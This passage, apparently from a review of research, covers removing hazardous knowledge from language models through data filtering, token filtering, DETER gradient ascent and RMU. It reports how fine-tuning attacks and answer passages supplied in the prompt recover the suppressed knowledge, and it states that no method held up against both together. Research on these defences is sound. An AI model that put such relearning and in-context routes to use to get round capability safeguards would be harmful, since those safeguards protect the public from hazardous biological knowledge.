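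Harmless reasoning examples did not revive the broad misbehaviour. With imitation, the rate even fell, from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent.

### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can avoid hidden knowledge by never teaching it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The simplest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

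O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and training on encyclopaedia articles did not change their scores on hazardous biology. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP biology and other materials cost their creators over $200,000.

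Removing whole documents also discards useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

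### Suppression during pretraining

A model trained on filtered data can still learn some of the unwanted subject from the documents that remain. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) therefore use some of the removed documents as negative examples. They rank the training documents by medical content and remove the highest-ranked until they have cut 20 per cent of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining documents, they take one gradient ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents. The step size is five times the usual one, or three times for the largest model.

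The table compares methods on models with about 1 billion parameters. The first four columns give the change in loss compared with the unfiltered model, which was trained on everything, so a positive number means worse predictions. The last column gives how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens needed |
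|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

DETER required over 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was worse at medical questions than the DETER model, but it needed about a fourteenth as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model. DETER damaged knowledge of biology less than RMU or token filtering did, but more than document filtering alone.

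Gradient ascent broke Qwen3-4B's answers to hinted questions but did limited harm in DETER. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it works because ordinary pretraining continues to support useful predictions elsewhere. An optimizer keeps running averages of past updates, and DETER keeps separate averages for ascent and pretraining steps. When the researchers used the same averages for both, small models seemed far more ignorant of medicine, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also did much more damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

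DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3-fold at 113 million parameters to 20-fold at 1 billion. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data, and every method eventually failed. The experiments used medical rather than dangerous knowledge, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in much larger models.

These token counts are far smaller than the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens a model needed to predict medical papers well, which it can partly do by learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested larger models, with far more pretraining, on their answers to questions.

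The DETER model also learned medicine more slowly than the filtered model, which had seen little of it. Training can make a subject harder to learn as well as remove knowledge of it, so slow relearning can't show how much knowledge is left. Deeb and Roger raise the same problem for any method designed to slow down fine-tuning.

### What filtering leaves open

A model can use information in its prompt even if it didn't learn that information in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and supplied a passage containing each answer. Models trained on filtered data answered well with the passage. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to answer even with the passage, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of methods held up when a model was both trained further and given the passage.

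Answering correctly when given the passage doesn't show that a model already knew the answer, but it still matters in practice because many systems can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could often read the page without the model's help. They also see a use for this weakness, since a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users.

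Filtering may also work only for knowledge. Other researchers found that models pretrained without toxic text sometimes resisted adversarial prompts less well after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how much a model has to know. Detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents, but a model can be rude or try to help with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering will do little to prevent contradictions or wrong guesses, which a model can produce without having read them.
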